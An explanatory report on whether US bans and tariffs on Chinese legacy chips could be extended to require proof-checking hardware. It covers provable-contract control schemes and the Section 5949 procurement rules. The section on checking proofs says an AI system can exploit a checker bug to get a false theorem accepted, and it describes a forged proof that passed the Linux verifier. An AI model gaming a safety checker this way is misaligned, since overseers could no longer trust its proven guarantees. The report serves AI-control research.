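# Could US bans and tariffs on Chinese legacy chips be extended to require proof-checking hardware?

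## What legacy chips are and why a safety requirement would have to reach them

Legacy chips are semiconductors made with older manufacturing processes, usually at 28 nanometres or larger. They are cheap, sell in enormous numbers, and do most of the sensing and switching inside physical equipment such as car brakes, factory valves and hospital pumps. Chinese factories make about a third of the world's supply. A US ban on federal purchases of Chinese legacy chips takes effect in December 2027, and an additional US tariff on them, currently zero, is due to rise in June 2027.

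Some AI safety researchers want dangerous machines to run on hardware that blocks any action until it has checked a mathematical proof that the action is safe. Such a scheme would eventually have to cover the same cheap chips. The US government is already deciding which of those chips are acceptable, which raises the question of whether its trade measures could one day include the safety requirement. That would be difficult because the measures depend on who made a chip or where, while the requirement would depend on what the chip does.

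### Where the line falls

A process node is a set of design rules and manufacturing techniques for chips, named by a length in nanometres. Smaller numbers generally mean newer technology, with more transistors in the same area. The length used to correspond to real features on the chip. Below about 14 nanometres, the names reflect marketing as much as physical dimensions, according to *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's chip factories by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Chipmakers use the newest nodes, at 5 nanometres and below, to make phone processors and the accelerators that run large AI models.

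Legacy chips are usually those made at 22 or 28 nanometres and larger, according to *Section 301 and China* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Official documents also call them "mature-node" or "foundational" chips. A boundary around that size makes engineering sense because below 22 nanometres, manufacturers have to replace flat transistors with fin-shaped ones, which makes chips harder and more expensive to design and produce.

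The definition of a legacy chip varies with its purpose. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, bars recipients from producing anything below 28 nanometres in China for ten years. Commerce Department regulations add other criteria, counting silicon wafers up to eight inches across and chips without three-dimensional packaging as legacy. The OECD, which wanted comparable statistics, split logic chips at 20 nanometres. Chinese industrial policy treats the 28-nanometre node, which Washington considers legacy, as advanced and courts foreign investment in it.

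None of these definitions gives much information about what a chip is for. A nanometre figure describes the factory process, and the Congressional Research Service points out that for some kinds of chip it does not even indicate performance. It would be little help in drafting a rule for the chips that move physical things.

### What the chips do

Mature-node chips made up 88 per cent of worldwide chip sales by volume in 2023 and 40 per cent by value, according to the Congressional Research Service. The OECD reports that microcontrollers are often made on nodes from 22 to 90 nanometres. A microcontroller is a small, cheap chip that combines a processor, memory and input/output connections, usually to run a single piece of equipment. Nodes from 90 to 180 nanometres are used for power-management chips and for analog chips, which handle continuously varying signals such as the voltage from a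 sensor. Many of the power semiconductors that switch heavy currents are made on even older nodes, up to 300 nanometres.

These parts work together in a loop. In an electric water pump, an analog chip amplifies the signal from a pressure sensor. Many times a second, the microcontroller compares the reading with a target and calculates how fast the motor should turn. Power transistors then switch the current that drives the motor. Much the same loop controls the drug dose in a hospital infusion pump, and another controls voltage in the inverter that connects solar panels to the grid. A car has many of these loops, including ones for braking, steering, battery charging and the windows.

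The Bureau of Industry and Security, a branch of the Commerce Department, sent companies a survey in 2024 and published the results in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. Among the 97 companies that reported on the chips in their products, the average car held over 1,700. Carmakers learned how much they depended on these chips when supplies ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ebrahimi (2024), in *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity*, puts the global car industry's loss from the shortage at over $210 billion.

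Most of those 1,700 chips could never check a proof. Diodes and power transistors, for example, don't run programs. The eighteen customs categories in the new American tariff, listed in the *Notice of Action* (2025) from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), give some idea of the mixture. One covers "processors and controllers" by name, and the others range from raw silicon and wafers to transistors, amplifiers and memory. A trade measure can sensibly cover the whole list, but a safety requirement would concern a much smaller part of it, mainly the chips that control when something moves.

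The research firm TrendForce estimated that China produced 34 per cent of the world's mature-node chips in 2024, a figure the Congressional Research Service still used in August 2026. The OECD measures factory capacity rather than output. By its count, factories in China could process 4.23 million wafers a month in September 2025 for logic chips of 20 nanometres and larger. (Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips; the OECD converts all sizes to an eight-inch equivalent.) That is more than Taiwan (2.48 million) and Japan (1.24 million) combined, and China has another 0.81 million wafers a month planned or under construction.

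These numbers are rough. Many factories can make several kinds of chip, and the OECD counts such a factory's full capacity under each kind, which can overstate capacity. *The Chip Landscape* (Kotasthane, 2025), a summary of the OECD paper, notes that Chinese companies under geopolitical scrutiny have little reason to disclose what they can produce, so the true figure for China is probably higher.

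### Why the proposal reaches old chips

The safety requirement comes from *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a paper by a physicist at MIT and a computer scientist at Beneficial AI Research. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to become far too capable for people to rely on inspecting or training them, so they look for a safeguard that does not depend on trusting the system. They propose mathematical proof, because a short, simple program can check a proof however clever its author was, and a false theorem has no valid proof. Secure hardware would let a command take physical effect only after checking evidence, such as a proof, that the command meets a specification, which is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the machine may do. Tegmark and Omohundro call this a provable contract, and they have in mind drones, robots, DNA synthesisers, weapons facilities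 and critical infrastructure as well as the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main example shows why legacy chips matter. A terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory synthesise the DNA, and spreads the virus by drone. GPUs that run only certified programs would stop this at the design stage, provided every GPU in the world complied. If some did not, the synthesiser and the drone would be the remaining barriers. In both machines, the parts that open a valve or drive a rotor are typically controlled by a microcontroller from a legacy production line. Without a check of its own, that microcontroller will execute any command in the right format, and a requirement that bound only the makers of advanced chips would not cover it. Not every legacy chip would necessarily need the circuitry, however. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear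 weapons and biohazard laboratories before moving on to GPUs and the factories that make them, and a single checking chip might guard a whole machine if no command could bypass it. The legal mandate they sketch applies to providers of "sufficiently powerful hardware", which describes a GPU better than a pump controller. The case for including legacy chips rests on the rest of their scheme, which treats the action as the source of danger, regardless of the chip's age.

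### Three legal tools and two kinds of test

A government that wants to influence which chips people use has three main tools. The first is a procurement ban, which bars public agencies from buying certain products. Private buyers remain free to buy them, though a company that sells to both may find it simpler to change its whole product line. Section 5949 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2023 is a procurement ban on products that contain chips from certain Chinese firms. The second tool is a tariff, a tax the importer pays at the border. The goods stay legal but cost more to import. The new tariff on Chinese semiconductors, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, comes on top of an existing 50 per cent duty. It will rise on June 23, 2027, to a rate that the US Trade Representative must announce at least thirty days earlier. The third tool is a technical requirement, which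 makes a product's design a condition of selling it, like the rule that new cars must have seat belts. It binds every manufacturer, domestic or foreign, and a manufacturer complies by changing the product.

A rule on chips can be an origin rule, which depends on who made a chip or in which country, or a function requirement, which depends on what the chip contains or can do. Section 5949 and the Section 301 tariff are both origin rules, but purchasing rules and tariffs don't have to be. Government buyers routinely write functional specifications, and even the tariff schedule makes technical distinctions. USTR's list separates transistors that dissipate less than one watt from those that dissipate more, though this only classifies them, and both categories face the same duty if they come from China.

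A chip's origin can mean the nationality of the company that made it or the country where it was made, and the two can differ. Texas Instruments, Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC all manufacture chips in China. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, products accounting for 66 per cent of sales contained, or probably contained, at least one chip from a Chinese-owned contract manufacturer. Including chips from foreign-owned factories in China raised the figure to 84 per cent. A ban that names companies and a tariff on a country's products therefore cover different sets of chips, even when they serve the same policy.

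Suppose a European company designs a 40-nanometre microcontroller for water pumps and has it made and packaged in Shanghai by SMIC, the large Chinese contract manufacturer. This would be an ordinary arrangement, because virtually all the chips from Chinese-owned factories in the survey came through American or European designers. Section 5949 names SMIC, so the chip fails the procurement test. The chip is also a product of China, so anyone who imports it as a loose component owes the tariff. If the designer then moves production to Dresden without changing the chip, it passes both origin rules.

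The Shanghai chip and the Dresden chip would both fail a function requirement for proof-checking circuitry, since neither has the circuit. If SMIC added a working proof checker to the Shanghai chip, it would meet the requirement, but federal buyers still couldn't purchase it. They could purchase the Dresden chip, even though it would still run the pump on any command it received. To change that, an American rule would have to apply to a German factory with no connection to China.

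## What proof-checking circuitry would do on a chip

To meet a function requirement, the designer of the pump's microcontroller would have to add a gate that can block a command and a test for when to block it. Tegmark and Omohundro derive both from several ideas, the oldest of which is proof-carrying code.

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a mathematical proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed it in the 1990s. Whoever receives the program can check the proof instead of trusting the programmer or the compiler that turned the program into machine instructions. According to *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), Java has long used a simple version in which the proof is a set of notes in the program about what type of data each part handles, and the receiving computer checks that the notes are consistent.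 Early work mostly proved modest properties like type consistency, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much stronger ones.

Provably compliant hardware, in their scheme, is a physical device that provably meets a specification. Their examples are a lock that opens only for the correct key, an aircraft that will not fly into buildings and a GPU that runs only proof-carrying code. The provable contract that governs such a device can accept several kinds of evidence, including a cryptographic signature. This matters for cheap chips because signatures are easier to handle than proofs. A provable meta-contract controls how other contracts change. For example, a water pump's contract might enforce a speed limit, and its meta-contract would determine who may raise that limit.

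### A speed limit for a pump motor

Suppose the pump's motor must never turn faster than 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). If the gate only had to vet one requested speed at a time, a circuit that compares the request with 3,000 would be enough. Proofs become useful when the gate must approve a program that will issue millions of commands in situations no one has tested.

The controller reads the motor's speed, *v*, and sets a drive level, *u*, a hundred times a second. The units of *u* are chosen so that the speed can rise by at most *u* rpm before the next reading, an assumption about the motor that engineers would have to establish by measurement. The specification is that *v*, starting from rest, never exceeds 3,000 rpm, whatever the operator requests. An AI system submits a new control program that sets *u* to the smaller of the operator's requested drive and 3,000 − *v*.

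The proof is by induction. The speed at rest is zero, which is within the limit. If the speed is within the limit at one reading, the program keeps *u* at or below 3,000 − *v*, so the speed at the next reading is at most *v* + (3,000 − *v*), which is 3,000. The limit therefore holds at every reading, however long the pump runs, which no amount of testing could establish.

On the device, the decision would go like this:

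1. The specification and the assumption about the motor already sit in protected memory, placed there by whoever has the authority to set them.
2. The AI system sends the program and its proof.
3. Trusted code on the device works out, from the program itself, exactly which statement needs a proof. Otherwise the sender could supply a valid proof about some other program, or about a laxer limit.
4. The checker reads the proof a line at a time. Each line names a rule and the earlier lines it uses, and the checker confirms that the rule really does give that conclusion.
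5. If the proof ends in the required statement, the gate opens and the controller installs the program. If not, the old program stays.

The checker reads only symbols. It does not measure the motor or require an explanation of why the program works.

Refusing a new program is harmless here because the old one keeps running. Refusal would be riskier if the gate also checked live commands, since a cooling pump that stops can do as much damage as one that runs too fast. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann describes an arrangement for such cases in which a monitor watches the main controller, a simpler backup controller can take over, and the certificate covers the behaviour of all three together.

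Real proofs can use the same algebra. Linux lets users load small programs into its core, the kernel, after a built-in analyser has confirmed that they won't write outside their allotted memory. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the analyser rejects. The program fills an 800-byte space in two pieces, and the second piece can be at most 800 bytes minus the length of the first. The analyser tracks the two lengths separately, each as a range from 0 to 800, so it calculates a possible total of 1,600 bytes. A proof of 33 steps and 852 bytes shows that the total can't exceed 800 bytes. Twenty of the steps only remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

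### Why checking is cheaper than finding

The proof format in *Keel* has 50 rules, which allow about 10⁵⁶ possible sequences of 33 rules, even before deciding which earlier lines each rule should use. A prover has to find a sequence that works, while a checker follows the one it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the 300-line Python verifier for Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics. The verifier takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

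Good provers narrow their search. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that breaking a proof into two independent halves leaves far fewer candidates to search. With two choices at each step, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, but two 20-step proofs have about two million in total. Even so, *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (2014), which attached safety proofs to circuit designs, reported that validating a proof was significantly faster than generating it.

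Checking a proof takes little computation only if the proof is reasonably short, and short proofs need a more elaborate checker. A minimal checker like Metamath's accepts only tiny steps. The Linux checker that Cai and colleagues set out to replace does whole pieces of arithmetic in a single step and has about 5,000 lines of code, in which they found 13 bugs. One rule for comparing products ignored that computer arithmetic can overflow. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 times 2 comes out as −128, so the rule could "prove" a falsehood, from which any conclusion follows. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step forgery that the old checker accepted as proof of safety for any program.

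An AI system can exploit a fault in a proof checker to get a false theorem accepted. *Keel* addresses this with a machine-checked proof that the new checker is correct. It also gives the checker a fixed budget of time and memory per byte of input, so that nobody can jam the system with an enormous proof. A chipmaker who built the checker into silicon would have even more reason to prove it correct, because a fault in the circuit would remain for the life of the chip.

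### On the controller or somewhere else

The checker could sit on the microcontroller that runs the pump. The device would then need no outside approval and could reject a bad program even if every computer it connected to had been hacked. Checking takes memory and time. On a server processor, *Keel* takes 12 to 13 microseconds for nearly all the proofs in its test set, and its peak memory use for the median proof is 13 kilobytes. If a microcontroller were a hundred times slower, a typical check would take a little over a millisecond. That is negligible when installing a program, but it is more than a tenth of the 10 milliseconds between speed readings. Caching would help, as Tegmark and Omohundro note, since a device that records which programs have passed has to check each of them only once.

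Memory is the tighter limit. Thirteen kilobytes would fit on a mid-range microcontroller but not on the cheapest ones, which have only a few kilobytes. The largest proof in the set needed 9.54 megabytes, more than nearly all microcontrollers have. The programs themselves are less of a problem. *Minimal Virtual Machines on IoT Microcontrollers* (2020) describes running Linux-style kernel programs on small chips with a 512-byte stack. *Femto-Containers* (2022) added a formally verified version that isolates several such programs from one another on one chip. Neither includes a proof checker like *Keel*.

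The alternative is to check the proof elsewhere, on a server or on a larger processor in the same machine. If the program passes, that computer signs it, and the microcontroller only has to verify the signature. In *From Rocq to Metal*, Bergeron and Gorna (2026) write a program's logic in Rocq, a proof assistant, and prove it correct on an ordinary computer rather than on the device. They then translate it into a compact form that runs on secure microcontrollers within 50 kibibytes of working memory. They tested a small transaction-signing program on a Ledger Flex, a device for holding cryptocurrency keys. They proved, among other things, that the program never drops or reorders any part of the transaction it has read.

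Their method also lets the platform's owner fix a set of theorems that developers must prove about every application, such as that the device never signs anything the user hasn't approved. A regulator could do the same with a speed limit. But the proof stays on the developer's computer, and Bergeron and Gorna list what the user must then trust, including the translation out of Rocq, two compilers, the interpreter on the chip, and the code that connects it to buttons and screens.

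Circuits that guard a microcontroller's software can be very small. *CASU* (2022), a design that protects software updates on low-end chips, adds 99 look-up tables and 34 registers to an earlier security block. (Look-up tables are the small units of logic in a reprogrammable test chip, and registers hold a few bits each.) *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) adds 302 look-up tables and 44 registers to the same block. Its "proofs" are cryptographic tokens showing that a device ran a particular piece of code, but they don't show whether the code was safe. Both designs ran on an open copy of a simple Texas Instruments microcontroller. They suggest that the hardware for signed approval would be cheap, but they give little indication of how large a real proof checker would be, and counts of look-up tables don't convert neatly into silicon area.

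With signed approval, the device has no evidence that anyone checked a proof. The signature on a carefully verified program looks just like the signature on a program that an employee approved to meet a deadline, and a thief with the key can approve anything. Many microcontrollers already verify signatures on their updates, so a rule that accepted this design would require little new from the chip, but it would rely heavily on the key holder to check proofs and protect the key.

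Using cryptography, a server could check the long proof and then produce a very short second proof that the check had succeeded, which the device could verify without trusting the server. *ZKProphet* (2025) gives a proof size of under 200 bytes and a verification time of under a millisecond for one widely used scheme. That time is not for a microcontroller, however, and the method relies on arithmetic with numbers hundreds of bits long, which small chips do slowly.

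None of this work has led to a commercial microcontroller with proof-checking circuitry. *Keel* is software for Linux servers, and the two security blocks are research prototypes. The Ledger Flex is sold commercially but doesn't check proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of Apple's chips that stores keys and performs encryption, as the kind of component they would build on. They acknowledge that parts of their scheme don't yet exist.

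### What a regulator would have to write down

A requirement for "proof-checking hardware" would mean very little until someone settled the following.

1. The specification, and who sets it. A chipmaker sells the same microcontroller for pumps, toys and lifts, and has no idea what the speed limit should be. The rule would have to require a chip that can enforce whatever specification somebody loads later, and then separately require somebody to load a sensible one. A perfect checker with an empty specification approves everything.

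2. What the gate controls. It might cover new programs, live commands or both. The rule would also have to deal with the debugging ports that let engineers write directly to a chip's memory, and say what the machine does after a refusal.

3. The proof format. This means the logic, the permitted rules and the way to encode them. The choice limits what anyone can prove. *Keel*'s rules cover true-or-false logic and fixed-width computer arithmetic, so a claim about probability or continuous motion would need a different format or a simplified version of the claim.

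4. The checker. The regulator could approve a single design or set a standard for many, and could insist on a proof of correctness like *Keel*'s. It would also have to decide whether manufacturers may update the checker after sale. Updates can fix bugs, but they give an attacker another way in.

5. The keys. Someone must sign specifications and updates, and someone must be able to cancel a stolen key on equipment that may stay in service for decades. If American law required the circuit, a factory in Shanghai might have to install keys that an American agency controls, and other countries might not want those chips.

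6. Tamper resistance. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, electric fields, pressure and so on, which would erase the device's keys or even destroy parts of it during an attack. They concede that an attacker could set off these defences on purpose to put equipment out of action. And no circuit inside a microcontroller can stop someone from connecting the motor straight to a power supply.

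7. The conformity test. A laboratory could feed the chip forged proofs and see whether it refuses them. Cai and colleagues did much the same in software, with 64 million altered certificates. A pass would apply to the sample on the bench, which leaves open how a buyer or customs officer would know that the next shipment is the same.

Ammann raises a related difficulty. When a proof passes between organisations, a recipient who had no part in the verification needs a reason to believe that the proof is about this system and not another. An origin rule avoids nearly all of these decisions because it needs only a list of companies or the name of a country.

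### What the proof leaves out

The most common objection to this approach is that a proof covers only the model of the world it assumes. If the pump's speed sensor reads 30 rpm too low, the approved program can let the motor reach 3,030 rpm, which is over the 3,000 rpm limit. An engineer who knows about the error can lower the program's threshold to 2,970 and prove again that the motor stays within the limit. If the sensor breaks and reads zero, the program will allow full drive at any speed, even though the proof is still valid.

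The gap is much wider for the dangers that worry Tegmark and Omohundro most. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that predicting which DNA is harmful would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

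*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, answers the general objection. It divides the problem into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. One reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a program proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in practice with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

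The guarantee is sound, but it is weaker than it seems for a machine that runs continuously. With an error rate of one in a million per reading and a hundred readings a second, the guaranteed probability is about 70 per cent after an hour and below 0.02 per cent after a day. These figures are lower bounds, and an actual pump might run for years without trouble. But they show that a model has to be extremely accurate for the guarantee to be useful over the life of a machine.

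Engineers can avoid some of this by making cautious assumptions instead of precise ones. In the motor model above, the speed rises by at most *u*, so the model already covers every load that slows the motor. Tegmark and Omohundro would add redundant sensors that check one another. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare incoming readings with the model while the machine runs, which might catch the sensor stuck at zero.

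Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, somebody must be able to accurately model the world it operates in. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs a plan that works only once, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. Their third reply, that any safety method rests on assumptions and a formal model at least puts them in writing, is harder to dispute.

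How much the objection matters depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing specifications is routine when designing automatic controllers but difficult in open-ended settings with vague concepts such as harm. They count a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier projects. Proving that a machine cannot make anything harmful would require the biology that the FAR.AI speaker considers out of reach. Legacy chips mostly do easier jobs, such as keeping a speed, pressure or temperature within limits. Proof is most practical for these jobs, although simple limiters are already available for many of them.

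*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for a more theoretical limit, that no finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. A proof-checking gate on a pump would therefore reject some safe programs, but this limit would not make it accept unsafe ones. A programmer whose work was rejected could write a simpler program.

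### Proofs have become easier to find

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI could not yet produce the proofs they needed. Cai and colleagues have since used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to develop the proofs behind *Keel*, the two largest of which total about 65,000 lines. The researchers chose the goals, the design and the theorems. They didn't have to trust the AI tools, because Lean, a proof assistant, checked every line.

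In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for its programme on mathematically guaranteed safety, for which it had set aside £18 million. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the same skills anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models instead.

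Even with better provers, someone must decide what to prove. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine with care. AI can help draft them, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed and often wrong in meaning. For example, an AI system could easily translate "The pump must never exceed 3,000 rpm" into a limit on the speed the program requests, not the speed the motor reaches. The formula would look fine, an AI system could prove it quickly, and a correct checker would accept the proof.

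Another problem is getting governments to agree. ARIA's programme was originally meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers that verify its outputs. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement had become less likely, and the programme had turned towards making software and infrastructure harder to attack.

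## The federal ban on buying chips from three Chinese makers

Section 5949 restricts federal purchases according to who made the chips. From December 23, 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and the memory-chip makers ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC).

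Congress passed the ban in December 2022, and its text appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* (2022). Congress left the details to the FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The regulations were due by December 2025. The Council asked companies for information in an advance notice in May 2024 and published a proposed rule on February 17, 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026), calls the proposed rule the second of three steps. There is no sign of a final rule as of early December 2026, so the details could still change. Congress could also amend the ban in a later defence authorization act, the annual law that created it.

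### Which chips the ban covers

The ban has no nanometre threshold, so it covers SMIC's newest chips as well as its oldest. The proposed definition of a semiconductor is broad enough to include diodes. The ban affects legacy chips mainly because SMIC makes so many of them.

The FAR Council justifies the ban on the grounds that a hostile manufacturer could hide a back door or malicious software in a chip during production, which is much harder to find once the chip is inside a finished product. Buyers can't easily inspect chips for this, so the ban excludes them by manufacturer instead. A requirement for proof-checking circuitry couldn't be enforced that way, because the manufacturer's name doesn't show whether a chip contains the circuitry.

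The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce can add a company to the list by publishing a finding that it is "owned or controlled by, or otherwise connected to" the government of a country of concern. They must first consult the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the FBI. The countries of concern are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and the Secretary of Commerce can designate others. "Otherwise connected to" is broad, but it still requires a connection to one of those governments, so officials couldn't list a private US chipmaker without one for leaving out a safety circuit. Until a company is listed, agencies can buy its chips even if it makes them in China.

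### What a product contains and what it controls

One of the statute's two prohibitions covers electronic products and services that include a chip from a listed company. The proposed rule defines an electronic product as anything with parts that have electrical, digital, magnetic, wireless, optical or similar capabilities, so an electric kettle and a pump with a control board both qualify.

The other prohibition applies only to critical systems. An agency may not buy an electronic product for such a system if that product uses another product containing a listed chip, even if the product being bought contains none. The FAR Council gives two examples: a control panel that enables an internet-connected device containing a listed chip, and a ground control station for a drone containing one.

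Critical systems are mainly national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. The Defense Department and the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which deals with supply-chain risks, can add others. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems don't count. A civilian agency that maps forests could therefore buy the same ground station if it didn't also buy the drone.

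The prohibition for critical systems depends partly on function, because a buyer has to know which devices a product will control. But whether those devices are allowed still depends on who made their chips.

JD Supra's *FY 2023 NDAA Muddies the Water* reports that an earlier version of the law would also have stopped contractors from using listed chips in their own operations. That version followed Section 889, an earlier ban on Chinese telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. In the compromise that passed, both prohibitions concern sales to the government, so a pump maker, for example, can use SMIC chips in its own factory and still win federal contracts.

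### A pump maker bids for a contract

Suppose that in 2028 a company offers to sell water pumps to an Army base. It assembles the pumps itself but buys the control boards from a supplier. The supplier gets its microcontrollers from the European designer in the earlier example, whose chips SMIC makes in Shanghai.

Before bidding, the pump maker must make a reasonable inquiry into whether its products contain listed chips. It can look at suppliers' websites, use commercial tools for tracing supply chains, and consult a planned Commerce Department website that will name the companies officials have added. Commerce may also publish a list of organisations that have certified their own products as free of listed chips. If the pump maker still doesn't know where the microcontroller came from, it must require the board supplier to make its own inquiry and certify the answer. The board supplier may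 in turn have to ask the chip designer.

No company in this supply chain has to examine a chip. Under the statute, contractors don't need outside audits and can reasonably rely on their suppliers' certificates. The proposed rule withdraws that protection if a company has reason to doubt a certificate. If the board supplier mistakenly certifies that its microcontrollers come from Dresden, the pump maker can repeat the mistake in good faith. The statute does not use the term "reasonable inquiry." Its text in the U.S. Code makes contractors responsible for "detecting and avoiding" listed chips, which sounds stricter, but it does not give a method.

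By bidding, the pump maker certifies that it has made the inquiry and will not supply listed chips, except those it discloses. If the board supplier replies that the microcontroller comes from SMIC, the pump maker can find another board, or it can disclose the chip and hope to sell the pump anyway. The disclosure must include whatever the company knows about the product's model number, the chip's producer, the facilities that designed, made, packaged and tested it, and any compliant alternatives. Army officials then decide whether an exception applies, whether to seek a waiver, or whether to buy from someone else.

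The seller's disclosure also has to describe what the chip does and how this affects the risk to the product. The pump maker would presumably explain that the microcontroller sets the motor's speed. But it has to do this only because SMIC made the chip, and it would not have to describe the Dresden version.

Companies might be reluctant to report problems with their own products, so the law offers a safe harbour. A company that reports a listed chip in a product someone else made cannot be held civilly liable or found unfit for federal contracts because of the report. Because the pump maker assembles its own pumps, it gets this protection only if it makes a "comprehensive and documentable effort" to identify and remove the chips.

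If the pump maker wins the contract, it must include the substance of the ban in its subcontracts, and its subcontractors must do the same with their own suppliers. The statute requires this "flow-down" in contracts for electronic parts or products. The proposed clause extends it to "all subcontracts and other contractual instruments", which, read literally, could include the pump maker's agreement with an office cleaner.

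Suppose the pump maker had found no listed chips before bidding, but the board supplier writes a year later that one batch contained SMIC microcontrollers. The pump maker would have 72 hours to notify the Army in writing. The deadline also applies when a company only has reason to suspect that a listed chip is present, and even when an exception might allow the chip.

The statute, by contrast, allows 60 days and requires notice only for critical systems, which would not normally include a base's water pumps. The FAR Council treats the 60 days as a maximum and argues that agencies can limit the damage more if they are told quickly. It compares the 72-hour deadline with those in similar rules, such as three business days for products from the Russian software company Kaspersky and one business day for prohibited telecommunications equipment. The comparison helps justify a short deadline, but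 it is weaker support for extending the duty to every electronic product, since Congress had limited it to critical systems.

Another duty applies to chip designers whose designs rely on American technology and who buy from SMIC or from a company that officials add to the list. The European designer probably qualifies, because American companies supply most chip-design software. If it is a subcontractor on a federal contract, it would have to tell its non-federal customers when products of a kind subject to the ban contain a listed chip. It could do this on its website or in its sales agreements. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Prohibit Acquisition of Semiconductors from China* (2026) suggests that this could have a broad effect on the market. Private customers could still buy the chips, but some would learn for the first time where their chips came from.

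### What agencies can still buy

Agencies can keep the equipment they already have when the ban takes effect. The statute also allows the use of listed chips throughout the life of that equipment, and the FAR Council interprets this to include replacement components and spare parts. A base that installs a pump with an SMIC microcontroller in November 2027 could still order a matching control board for it in 2045. This is a large exception for industrial equipment, which often runs for decades. A safety requirement with the same exception would not cover many of the machines it was meant to protect.

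Most commercial services are exempt too. A hotel that rents rooms to federal employees doesn't have to investigate its televisions and door locks, because the risk is low and the government is a small part of its business. Information technology and telecommunications services remain under the ban. Electronic services that are incidental to a contract, such as a contractor's own payroll system, are also exempt.

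Until December 23, 2028, the ban does not apply to commercial products and services with no alternative source. If officials add a chipmaker to the list after an agency signs a contract, the contractor can keep supplying that company's chips unless it and the agency modify the contract to add the restriction.

After that, an agency would need a waiver. The agency head can grant one for up to two years at a time if the waiver could not reasonably be expected to compromise critical national security interests and no compliant product is available when needed, at US market prices or at a price that is not prohibitive. The agency head must consult the Secretary of Commerce about supply, and either the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence about security. Separately, five senior officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, can grant waivers that serve critical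 national security interests. Each waiver requires a report to Congress within 30 days.

The FAR Council says exceptions and waivers are a temporary step toward compliance, not "an indefinite reprieve", but neither the statute nor the proposed rule limits how often an agency can renew a two-year waiver. The White House budget office must report to Congress by September 2028 on how the ban is working and whether the waivers are useful.

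The ban would cover ordinary commercial goods only because officials plan to include them. Federal law generally exempts commercial products and small purchases from new procurement statutes that don't mention them, unless officials determine in writing that an exemption would not be in the government's best interest. Section 5949 mentions neither. The FAR Council plans to make these determinations for commercial products and small purchases, and the head of federal procurement policy plans to make one for off-the-shelf goods. Without them, the ban would not cover most of the everyday products that contain legacy chips.

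### What the ban would cost

The FAR Council estimates a total cost of $1.86 billion over ten years before discounting, or $1.40 billion at a discount rate of 7 per cent. Companies would bear nearly all of it, and the government's share would be about $61 million. The first year would cost $530 million, and later years around $150 million each.

These are the main items in the first year:

| Item | How the estimate works | Cost |
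|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | 550,000 registered companies at $352 each | $193.6 million |
| Inquiries by prime contractors | 45,900 companies at about $1,118 each | $51.3 million |
| Inquiries by suppliers | 229,500 companies at $380 each | $87.2 million |
| Replacing products that companies resell or use | 2,295 companies at $50,000 each | $114.8 million |
| Redesigning products that companies make | 115 companies at $325,000 each | $37.4 million |
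| Government training and reviews | Mostly staff training | $40.9 million |

The published text gives $152 million as the cost of redesigning products. This seems to be a labelling error, since $152 million is the combined cost of replacement and redesign.

More than a third of the first-year cost is the time companies would spend reading the rule. The estimates for finding and replacing chips are much less certain. The government takes the number of prime contractors from procurement records and assumes that 85 per cent of the relevant companies sell electronic products or services. It has no data on how many of their suppliers would have to make inquiries, so it assumes five for each prime contractor. It allows twelve hours for a prime contractor to investigate everything it sells to the government and four hours for a supplier to investigate a single product. That might be enough time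 for a company that sells one model of pump, but it would cover little of the work for a carmaker whose vehicles each contain over 1,700 chips.

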